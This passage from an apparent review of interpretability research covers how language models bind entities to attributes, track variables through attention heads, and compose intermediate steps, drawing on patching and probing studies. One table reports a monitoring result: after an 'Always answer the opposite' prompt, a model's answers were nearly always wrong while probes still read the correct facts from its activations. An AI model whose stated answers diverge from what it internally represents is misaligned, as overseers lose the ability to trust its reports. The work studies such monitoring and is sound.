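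Models do not use this mechanism for every task. In a multiple-choice task, a related model, Tulu-13b, had to keep track of which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Researchers took the activations at the end of each option from a text with the letters swapped and copied them into the original run. This was almost enough to swap the model's answers, even though the tokens at those positions were the same in both texts. The activations must have contained the letter itself, because a shared marker would have been the same in both texts.

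### Constituent, index or pointer?

A marker means nothing by itself, but that need not disqualify it as a constituent, because logical notation has parts of the same kind. One could write the two facts as "x is Alice, x lives in Paris, y is Bob, y lives in Rome". Here x is part of the formula even though it contributes only by recurring. Exchanging x and y throughout changes nothing, while exchanging them only in the statements about cities gives each person the other's home. LLaMA's answers followed the same pattern.

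The marker does well on the four questions. Researchers can estimate it, later processing depends on it, it works with new names and attributes, and it distinguishes one pairing from the other. It is a constituent in the same sense that a variable is. "Index" describes its job more exactly than "pointer" does, because the marker on Paris doesn't give the location of its match, and later processing has to search for it.

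The names and cities are also closer to classical constituents here than they are in a tensor product, because Alice and Paris each have a separate vector at their own token. The model can therefore attach a marker to each vector by adding it. If one vector had to hold both sentences, addition would not preserve which name goes with which city.

### Reading out whole facts

If the account is right, we should be able to read complete facts from the activations by finding the words and then matching their markers. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this for Tulu-2-13b in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. A similarity measure then assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the most similar marker, producing propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

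To find the directions that contain markers, the researchers first erased the difference between two pairs by moving both markers to their midpoint. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country would together restore the right answers. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough. Swapping two names' activations within those dimensions swapped which country the model matched to each name, even in texts with three people, although the dimensions were found using texts with two.

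Each test text contained six facts about two people. The table shows how often each method got all six right (%).

| Text | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple template | 97 | 100 |
| Short story | 55 | 93 |
| Story in Spanish | 26 | 40 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite" | 98 | 7 |

When 50 random dimensions replaced the marker dimensions, the probes could find the words but not pair them, so they never got all six facts right. In the last row, the model's activations still contained the correct pairs, but its answers did not. However, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second and third people in a text with three, so the method already worked less well on slightly longer lists.

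### Three ways to find the answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) also found a problem with the account itself, which is that retrieval by order works poorly in the middle of longer lists. The paper tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on texts with up to 20 groups of names and things.

In their main experiment, they replace the vector at the last token of the question, just before the model retrieves the answer, with the corresponding vector from a second text. In their example, the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The answer to the original question is "tea", but the patched vector could lead the model to answer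 "ale", "jam" or "pie" instead.

| Mechanism | What the patched vector specifies | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | pie |

Positional retrieval uses the order marker described earlier. It dominated when the patched vector specified a group near the start or end of the list. For groups in the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model had only an approximate position.

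In lexical retrieval, the model uses the name itself as the label. The token "tea" comes after "Tim", so it can carry information about Tim, and the model can find it directly when asked about Tim. This mechanism was strongest in the middle of the list when the answer came last in its group.

Searching for an answer by the word it is paired with fails when the answer comes first. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" contains nothing about tea because these models' attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so a search for tea will not find it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model answers "Who loves tea?" by using a pointer to Tim. The token "tea" in the statement picks up the pointer, "tea" in the question collects it, and the last token uses it to find Tim. They call this reflexive retrieval because the pointer comes from the token it leads back to.

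The reflexive mechanism and a plain copy of "pie" predict the same output, so the patched vector might have contained the answer itself. To test this, the researchers changed the answer in the other text to "cod", a word absent from the original text. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the vector just before retrieval, but it did when they patched it one layer later, which showed that it could output a word absent from the text. The earlier vector therefore evidently specified what to look for but did not contain the word.

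That is a pointer in the full sense. It makes a poor constituent on its own because, although it identifies "cod", it affects the answer only if "cod" also appears in the text. The lexical label is a better candidate because its vector contains information about both Tim and tea.

### How well the mixture predicts behaviour

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula. If the patched vector specifies group P by position, L by name and R by pointer, the score for the answer in group i is

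score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L), if i = L + w_ref(R), if i = R.

N is a bell curve centred on P. Its width σ depends on P, so that the curve can be wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one group. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers.

The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's answers and compared its predictions with held-out results on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The full formula scored 0.95 on average. A formula that put all the probability on group P scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely. Replacing only the bell curve with a single spike at P gave 0.85, so including the blurring of position improves the predictions even when the other terms are present. Leaving out the lexical term barely affected the score when the answer came first in its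 group (0.94), but lowered it to 0.75 when the answer came last.

For each combination of P, L and R, the researchers averaged the results of 150 patches before fitting the formula. A score of 0.95 therefore describes how well the formula fits these averages, not the share of individual answers it predicts. It shows that three simple signals account for nearly all of the average effect of a patch, at least in short, regular texts. When long stretches of filler separated the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse.

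### The mixture depends on how the model encodes position

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 models. In the 13 that apply rotary position embeddings the same way in every layer, positional retrieval had the largest share of the three mechanisms. The other nine treat position differently in different layers, as many newer models do, and in these the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. The positional share ranged from 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B to 22 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

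Since these models differ in many other ways, Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with the same training settings. In one, only layers restricted to a short window of preceding text receive position information. Its ratio of positional to other retrieval was 0.14, compared with 0.30 in the standard model. A probe identified an item's place in a list of 20 less often than in the standard model (83 per cent of the time, compared with 95), but it still identified the object paired with the item 99 per cent of the time.

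The two small models also made different mistakes. When picking one of four long labels that shared two of their four words, the standard model was right 85 per cent of the time and the second model 57 per cent. When looking up several items at once, the standard model was right 35 per cent of the time and the second model 86 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if the second model relies more on a label's wording and less on its position.

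Order markers can have parts. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activations at the answers formed a rough grid, with people along one direction and relations along another. Jose's current home would be in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

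Dai and colleagues asked the models to complete analogies such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", where Perm is Sean's current home. Shifting the activations one step along the relation direction raised the score of Jose's answer for the next relation and lowered the score of the original answer. Disturbing the activations in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy. The person and the relation thus behave like separate parts of the marker, although both still seem to be positions in an order.

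### Two facts on one token

All these schemes work most easily when each fact has its own token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested what happens when two facts have to share one. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the model learns what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes only at the word "food". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepares or consumes what, and much larger open models often failed. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the study, did best when facts shared a word, but the researchers did not examine their internals, so we don't know how they did it.

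A token can hold information about two people that the model can't use freely. In lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", probes on Qwen3-32B recovered Alice's trait from Bob's tokens as well as from her own. The researchers then tried to exchange two people's traits by patching. The model's answer about who was tall changed when they patched those people's own tokens, but not when they patched the tokens of the people who came next, even though a probe could read the trait there.

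However, patching the information on Bob's tokens did change the answer to "Who came after Alice?", and shifting it towards the opposite of Bob's trait made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had conflicting traits. Alice's tallness on Bob's token is therefore a part that the model can use for some questions but not others. The probe weights for the current person's traits and for the previous person's were also nearly uncorrelated (0.11), and the relations among the traits differed between the two. This is some evidence against a single reusable pattern for "tall" that the model moves from role to role, though probe weights are only an indirect guide to the patterns they detect.

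Models do not seem to gather all the pairs into one record either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B and found no consistent account of every box's contents in the final token's vector. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) concludes that models reread a pairing from its source when a question requires it. In its test with two coloured things, a probe at one thing's token recovered that thing's colours only slightly better than the other's, and the advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler.

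### Heads that look at the right city

If models reread pairings, some attention heads must do the reading. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) shows that checking which heads attend to the correct city, an obvious way to find them, can fail badly. Xu gave three models with about a billion active parameters texts of the form "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Bob lives in", and picked the five heads in each model that attended most selectively to the correct city. Xu then removed these heads by replacing their outputs with average values. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

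| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that attend to the correct city | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Five chosen after excluding first-token heads | −16.2 | −0.8 | +3 |
| Heads that attend to the previous token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |

Removing Pythia's supposed binding heads raised its accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text, as heads often do when no other token is relevant to their function, and they attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one. Excluding such heads gave a set that did seem necessary for Pythia's accuracy. In OLMo, where most heads attend mainly to the first token, the same filter discarded the useful heads, and removing the replacements it selected made almost no difference.

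A necessary control is to remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. For Pythia's original five heads, this control caused a drop of 7.6 points. The filtered set came partly from other layers, including the first, where Xu found in another task that removing almost any heads can do great damage. The 16.2-point drop from removing the filtered set therefore needs its own random-head control before it counts as strong evidence.

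Removing heads one at a time can also reveal opposite effects within a group. Of OLMo's original five heads, three helped the task, one hindered it by 13 points, and one had no effect.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. Pythia gave the correct city a higher score than the wrong one in 73 per cent of the texts, but its top answer was often neither. Removing heads could therefore raise its accuracy just by making it more likely to name a city. For this reason, Xu also measured the gap between the two cities' scores. Removing the heads widened that gap as well, so they had been interfering with the pairing.

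Even with these controls, removing heads shows only that the model depends on them. A head that attends to the previous token might be essential because it copies names to neighbouring words, before anything matches Bob with Rome. Swapping what a head outputs about the two pairs would be a sharper test, as it was for the markers. If the head carries the pairing, the model should then confidently give Alice's city for Bob.

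## Following chains of variables: how attention moves patterns between positions

To say where Bob lives, a model has to move "Rome" from the token position where the text mentions it to the position where the model answers. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Each head selects earlier positions to copy from, and transforms what it copies before adding it to the residual stream at the new position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that different weights control the selection and the copying. The way later positions find a pattern can therefore change while its content stays the same, and vice versa.

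### Matching and copying

A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting much larger weights. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream.

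Suppose a program contains the lines a = 5 and d = 8, followed by b = a. At the last "a", a head has to fetch the 5. The two candidates might have the following invented vectors.

| Earlier token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 8 | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |

If the query is (4, 0), the scores are 4 and 0, and the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. The head copies (1.98, 1.04), which is nearly the value for 5. With a query of (0, 4), it would copy nearly the value for 8.

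For this to work, the key at "5" has to indicate that the 5 belongs to a. The token "5" is the same in every program, so an earlier head must have copied the variable's name there. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes this arrangement in a transformer that learned to look up variables and add their values. The transformer's first layer copies each variable's name onto the constant that follows it. The second layer's weights give the highest attention scores to pairs of positions that have received the same name.

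Larger models also use labels of this kind. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Some heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature marked Sally as the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed this feature from the keys of a group of heads, but not from their values. "Sally" was still available to copy, but the heads no longer selected it, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

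Which heads carry a pattern can reverse its effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at the word "banana" contribute to the answer. One group of heads carries them when the colour is right and turns them into a feature for plausible properties, while another group carries them when it is wrong and turns them into a feature for discordant statements. Kamath and colleagues changed only the colour features that entered these heads' queries, from yellow towards red, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The features at "banana" differed somewhat between the two original questions, but the intervention left them unchanged, so they cannot explain this result.

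A pattern's effect in a transformer depends on both the weights and the rest of the input, because the input determines which heads carry the pattern between positions.

One can also describe attention in terms of roles and fillers. Without the softmax, a head with query q would compute the sum of (q·k)v over all earlier positions, where k and v are a position's key and value. Binding each value to its key with a tensor product, adding up the bindings and unbinding the total with q gives exactly the same result. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes a similar reading, in which attention approximates a vector symbolic architecture, with keys as roles and values as fillers. This is an interpretation; Dhayalkar suggests ways to measure how well particular heads fit it, but reports no experiments.

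The softmax also reduces the mixing of values. If the key for 8 were (0.5, 1), the scores would be 4 and 2, and plain unbinding would mix in half as much of the 8 as of the 5. With the softmax, it would be about a seventh as much. A transformer also doesn't need to add the bindings together, since each key and value stays at its own token.

### One program, twelve layers

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs that require several such steps in a row. Each program has 16 assignments and a query. A shortened one might read:

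d = 2, e = d, a = 5, b = a, g = a, c = b, #c:

The last item is a query for the value of c. Finding it takes three steps, from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 5. The lines for d and e form a separate distractor chain, and g = a is a distractor that branches off the correct chain. The queries were split evenly among chains of one, two, three and four steps. The distractor chains were often long too, so the model could not succeed by picking the number at the start of the longest chain.

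The model had 12 layers with 8 heads each, and it learned only from 450,000 of these programs. Its accuracy rose in two jumps.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Guess a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Mostly give the number in line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Up to 99.9% | Follow the chain |

The second method works fairly often because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Six training runs from different random starting points all went through the same three phases.

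To find out where the number was at each layer, Wu and colleagues patched in activations from a run with a different number, for example 9 instead of 5. If patching the stream at one token and one layer made the model answer 9, that token held the number that the model was going to use. They also patched the outputs of single heads. Applied to the program above, their average results for answers below the second line give roughly this sequence:

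1. Up to about layer 6, the 5 is at its own token, in a = 5.
2. Head 6.5 (a head in layer 6), with some help from head 7.7, copies it to the "a" in b = a.
3. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 copy it to the "b" in c = b, and from there to the "c" in the query.
4. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 copy it to the final colon, where the model produces its answer.

The pattern for 5 thus ends up at tokens that are letters in the text, where it still works as a 5. Head 8.3 takes part in two steps of the chain, which Wu and colleagues see as evidence that the number has a similar form at each position. Their inference is reasonable, although the other heads seem more specialised.

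The model kept its earlier shortcut throughout training. When the answer is in line 1 and the chain has more than one step, a head copies the answer directly to the colon in an early layer. At the end of training, changing the colon's activations at layer 2 still changed the answer in over 80 per cent of programs with the answer in line 1. The shortcut depends on the program's length, and accuracy on these programs fell sharply when they had fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The model therefore reaches near-perfect accuracy on programs of the usual length by using two methods, only one of which follows the variables.

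A head can also copy a pointer to content instead of the content itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes sixteen heads that do this in a model that handles images and text. These heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, copy a pointer from a word for a shape to a later colon, where the model uses it to read a letter from the image. Patching the values these heads copied redirected the model to a different letter in 87.5 per cent of cases.

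### Is the name separate from the number?

The stream at the "5" in a = 5 should contain both the number and the name of the variable. Wu and colleagues tested whether these are separate parts of the vector. They reduced its 512 dimensions to 256 principal components, then used probes to select the 10 components that best predicted the number and the 26 that best predicted the name. Swapping only the number components between two programs had the intended effect 92.17 per cent of the time, compared with 87.08 per cent for swapping only the name components.

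The experiment with two mentions of France lacked this kind of test because it replaced the whole vector. When a number swap succeeds, the name has presumably survived, because later positions can't retrieve the number without it. A control that swapped as many randomly chosen components would make the result even stronger.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model with 10 per cent of the possible pairs of variable and number withheld. It learned to handle the withheld pairs as well as a model that had seen them all. Unlike in the list experiments, the network itself had not encountered these pairs. But each letter and digit had appeared in its usual place in other pairs, so this is weak systematicity in Hadley's sense.

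The model could also follow chains of up to 13 steps, although it had trained on at most four. Accuracy remained high as long as the answer was not in the first two lines. The sequence above cannot fully explain this, because it covers about one step per layer and starts around layer 6 of 12. Positions may copy pointers as well as numbers, though Wu and colleagues did not test this. If the "b" in c = b copies the information that b refers to a, a later layer can skip straight to whatever a refers to. The distance covered can double each time, and four doublings would be enough for 13 steps. The number could then reach the answer by several routes, which might also explain why patching single tokens stopped working partway along the four-step chains.

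They looked for a single vector that contained the whole program, using probes at the end of each line to read off the current value of every variable. The best probe got 30.87 per cent of the assigned values right, and the complete list right only 8.90 per cent of the time. A more complex probe might do better, but the interventions suggest that the model simply leaves each number at its token and moves it only when a chain requires it.

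### What a plot of clusters can show

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, report a "binding subspace" in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 1,000 random programs with 26 variables and recorded the activations at layer 20 wherever a program referred to a variable. They trained a probe to predict the variable from these activations and kept the 30 dimensions with the largest probe weights. They then plotted the activations in these dimensions using UMAP, which arranges points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close together. Each variable formed its own cluster.

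The clusters are good evidence that the variable's letter can still be recovered from the activations, but they provide no evidence of a link between the letter and its value. Zhao and Du chose the 30 dimensions because they separate the variables, so a plot of those dimensions should show the variables apart. The activations also come from the token that names the variable. The stream at the letter v starts with the vector for v, and some of that vector could easily remain at layer 20 even if the model hasn't bound v to anything.

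Wu and colleagues also selected components with a probe and plotted them with UMAP, but avoided both problems. They looked for the variable's name at the token for its value, where the name could be present only if the model had moved it there. They then confirmed the components' role by swapping them. Zhao and Du could run a similar test by swapping the 30 dimensions between two variables and checking whether the model then looks up the other variable's value.

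Their evidence about attention heads is better, though it doesn't concern the subspace. They removed the eight heads that attended most strongly from each use of a variable to its definition, then tested how well each model filled in missing variable names in real code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the score on Python fell from 0.890 to 0.853, compared with 0.882 when they removed eight random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.335 to 0.265, but removing random heads already lowered it to 0.295.

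### From words to variables and back

The programs give the model its variables' names. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which the model has to come up with the variables itself. Llama3-70B saw two complete examples of a rule and an incomplete third one:

- ABA: pen sky pen, cup rain cup, fish door … (the answer is "fish")
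- ABB: pen sky sky, cup rain rain, fish door … (the answer is "door")

The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between particular words could not help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work, in this order:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third word of each complete example. They attend to the earlier occurrence of the same word, but what they copy is mainly its place in the example. "First" amounts to the variable A and "second" to the variable B.
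2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third words of the examples and use the variables there to predict that the next word will be an A or a B.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, turn the predicted variable back into a word. They attend to the first or second word of the incomplete example and copy it.

The abstraction heads use the separation between matching and copying. The identity of the words determines where the heads attend, but their output contains little information about that identity.

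To test this, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of examples such as "pen sky pen" and "sky pen pen". The third word is the same in both, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying activations at that word from one prompt to the other should therefore change the variable without changing the word. This pushed the model towards the other rule's answer, and the effect came from a fairly small number of early heads. Copying the outputs of certain middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt had the same effect. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the incomplete example.

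Removing the highest-scoring heads of any kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when nearly all the heads were gone. This is a weaker control than Xu's random heads, because the lowest-scoring heads may do little in any task.

The variables are not completely abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also somewhat similar when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates symbol processing, and suggest that the leftover information about words could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

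A more serious difficulty is that the third word is an A exactly when the rule is ABA. A pattern that seems to represent "this word is an A" could therefore equally represent "this example follows ABA", a label for the whole rule rather than a variable belonging to one word. The induction heads are also largely the same heads that produce function vectors, patterns that represent the task a prompt's examples illustrate (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82). A rule such as ABCBA could help distinguish these readings because it assigns different variables to different words. If the patterns represent variables, changing the variable at one word should affect only the predictions that depend on that word.

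On either reading, the pattern can be reused. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the three stages in three families of models. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one. Patches from the induction stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens.

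### The same result without attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two rules, with one example per prompt. Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the other two kinds of head did not appear. Instead, the two words of the incomplete example occupied separate subspaces at the last position, and later layers seemed to rotate these subspaces so that the right word reached the output. A transformer can therefore apply such a rule without using Llama3-70B's three-stage method.

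Li and Webb then averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and, separately, over matching ABB prompts. They subtracted one average, added the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. How often it switched depended heavily on how varied the training data were.

| Training data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | Near 0 |
| 100,000 different prompts | 100 |
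| Vocabulary of 100 words, two rules | 5 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten rules | 95 |
| Every word always an A or always a B | Near 0 |

The models trained on 200 prompts failed to generalise. But the models with two rules and 100 words did well on new prompts, and so did the models whose words always had the same role in training, as long as the words kept those roles in the new prompts. These models evidently solved the task without the pattern that the intervention changes. When Li and Webb trained the small-vocabulary models far longer, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off.

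The transformer's design mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher when Li and Webb removed features of attention that seemed useful for symbols, such as separate matrices for queries, keys and values. It was 100 per cent in all five runs of a multilayer perceptron with no attention. The perceptron also reached 100 per cent on a task like the one with Alice and Bob, for which language models use binding IDs.

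Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. The perceptron's result could also mean that the flip rate is too easy a test. A perceptron has no separate stream for each word, so the researchers had to add the difference between the two averages to its entire hidden state. Any network with a single direction for "the rule is ABB" would pass, whether or not it represented any word as an A or a B. The perceptron also had a fixed set of inputs for each position, so it could learn separate weights for the third word and never had to search for a word whose position varied. Following a chain of variables does require such a search, because the line that defines a variable can be almost anywhere in the program.

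## Swapping one concept in the middle of a computation

The programs with variables include every step in the text, but many questions leave a step out. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first infer that the state is Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Or it could have learned to go straight from such sentences to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the intermediate step, Texas, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and replaced it with another state.

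### From Texas to California

The researchers trained an auxiliary network of 30 million features to do approximately the same work as the model's multilayer perceptrons. They then traced how its active features contributed to one another and to the answer. The tracing suggested three steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
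3. These and the Texas features together favour "Austin".

A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside these steps.

Because the tracing describes the auxiliary network, the researchers tested the steps by changing activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the capital-naming features, and Claude named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the capital-naming features made Claude give answers that were not capitals.

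The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into this computation.

### Operation, word and language

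Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The request has three parts: the operation (opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. They replaced each part separately.

| Part replaced | Where | Source of the new features | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | An English request for a synonym | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
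| Word | Early layers, at "small", "petit" or "小" | The English request with "hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | The request in another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

Each replacement changed only the operation, the word or the language of the answer and left the other two alone, as replacing one word in a written request would. This suggests that Claude does not have an unrelated pattern for each of the twelve possible combinations of two operations, two words and three languages. If it did, we would not expect features from an English request for a synonym to produce a French synonym when inserted into a French request for an opposite. The patterns have three of the four properties we required of a constituent: they can be replaced separately, later layers use them, and they work in requests they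 did not come from.

The fourth was that rearranging the parts should change the whole, and this request cannot test that. "Small" cannot be the operation and "opposite" is not the word to be reversed, so the parts have only one sensible arrangement. Claude could tell them apart by their content alone, without marking their roles.

The swaps also worked less neatly than the table might imply. The researchers had to make the synonym features about six times as active as they were in the prompt they came from, so other parts of the network probably helped represent the operation too. They report examples rather than success rates, and say that their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

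A feature for adding numbers is a more surprising case of reuse. It is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active when Claude has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9 = 18.

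The effect of a pattern still depends on where it is activated. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for the last word of the second line are often active at the line break, before it starts writing that line. In one poem, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned words "rabbit" and "habit" and activated the one for "green" at different tokens. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break, presumably because later stages of the computation read the planned word from that position.

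### Two routes to the same answer

Finding the capital of the state that contains Dallas means applying one function to the result of another, or g(f(x)). Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested whether models always compute f(x) on the way. They used eighteen tasks, including these:

| First step, f | Second step, g | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | Spanish translation | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
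| Director of a film | Year of birth | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Country of a park | Capital | Mount Rainier National Park → United States → Washington, D.C. |
| Add 100 | Double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |

Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input. The prompts did not mention the middle step, to avoid encouraging the model to take it.

Most of the analysis concerns a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters. Even when this model could do each step separately, it failed at the combination in 20 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. A symbol system that could do both steps and pass the result of the first to the second would always succeed at the combination.

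To see how the model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to score every word in the vocabulary. If "authentic" ranks near the top before "auténtico" does, the model has probably computed the opposite first. This usually happened in the translation task. In the film task, the director's name hardly ever ranked near the top before the year of birth did. Of the individual examples, 82 per cent had either a strong sign of the middle step or almost none.

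The logit lens is a kind of probe, so they also used activation patching to test whether later layers use the middle step. Suppose one prompt calls for the Spanish opposite of "small" and another for the German opposite of "hot". In the second run, "cold" appears at some point as the middle step. If later layers use that step, copying the activation from that point into the first run should move its answer towards "frío", the Spanish for "cold". For the translation tasks, the average changes in the answers' scores were as follows.

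| Answer | In the example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original word, original language | Spanish for "big" | −0.95 |
| Original word, other language | German for "big" | −0.40 |
| New word, original language | Spanish for "cold" | +0.20 |
| New word, other language | German for "cold" | +0.24 |

The third row matters most. "Frío" was not the correct answer to either prompt, so its rise means that the first run translated the copied "cold" into Spanish. But the German answer rose slightly more, so the copied activation must also have contained either the German word or something like an instruction to translate into German. The original answer lost far more than either new one gained, so the patch evidently disrupted the computation more than it redirected it.

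The evidence for a usable middle step was weaker in other tasks. Patches had smaller effects on questions about companies, though the effects were larger in examples that showed a middle step than in those that didn't. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch seemed mainly to carry over the other problem's final answer.

The best predictor of the route was how well a single shift could take the model from question to answer. For each task, the researchers looked for one vector that, when added to the input's starting vector, came close to the vector the model uses to output the answer. The better this worked, the fewer signs of a middle step they found (r² = 0.65 over the twelve tasks with enough correct answers, and 0.66 on average over five models). The route was only weakly related to whether the model answered correctly.

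Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relation as a single step if it learned to represent it well as one during training, and otherwise composes it from smaller steps. The idea is attractive, but the evidence covers only twelve tasks, and the measure may partly reflect the type of answer each task requires. Years of birth probably have similar output vectors, so a single shift could come close to all of them without distinguishing one film from another.

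The direct route resembles Chalmers's network, which turned active sentences into passive ones without first recovering the words. So a correct answer to a two-step question does not show that the model used a constituent for the middle step. Researchers have to check this for each task, and sometimes for each example.

### Vectors for words the model could say

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, because the directions that represent a word change from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. It measures how a small change to the stream at a given layer affects the model's later output.

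A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final layer changes as one number in the earlier layer changes. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 texts and averaged them over the texts, the token positions where the change could be made, and all positions from there onwards. Multiplying the model's output matrix by the average table gives one J-lens vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small push most increases, on average, the model's tendency to output "spider" at that position or later in the text.

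The averaging matters because a number's effects in different texts can cancel. Suppose the stream had two numbers. Raising the first by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. Raising the second by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 in the first text and raises it by 0.1 in the other. The average rates of change are 2 and 0, so the J-lens vector for "spider" is (2, 0), even though the second number affects the score in both texts.

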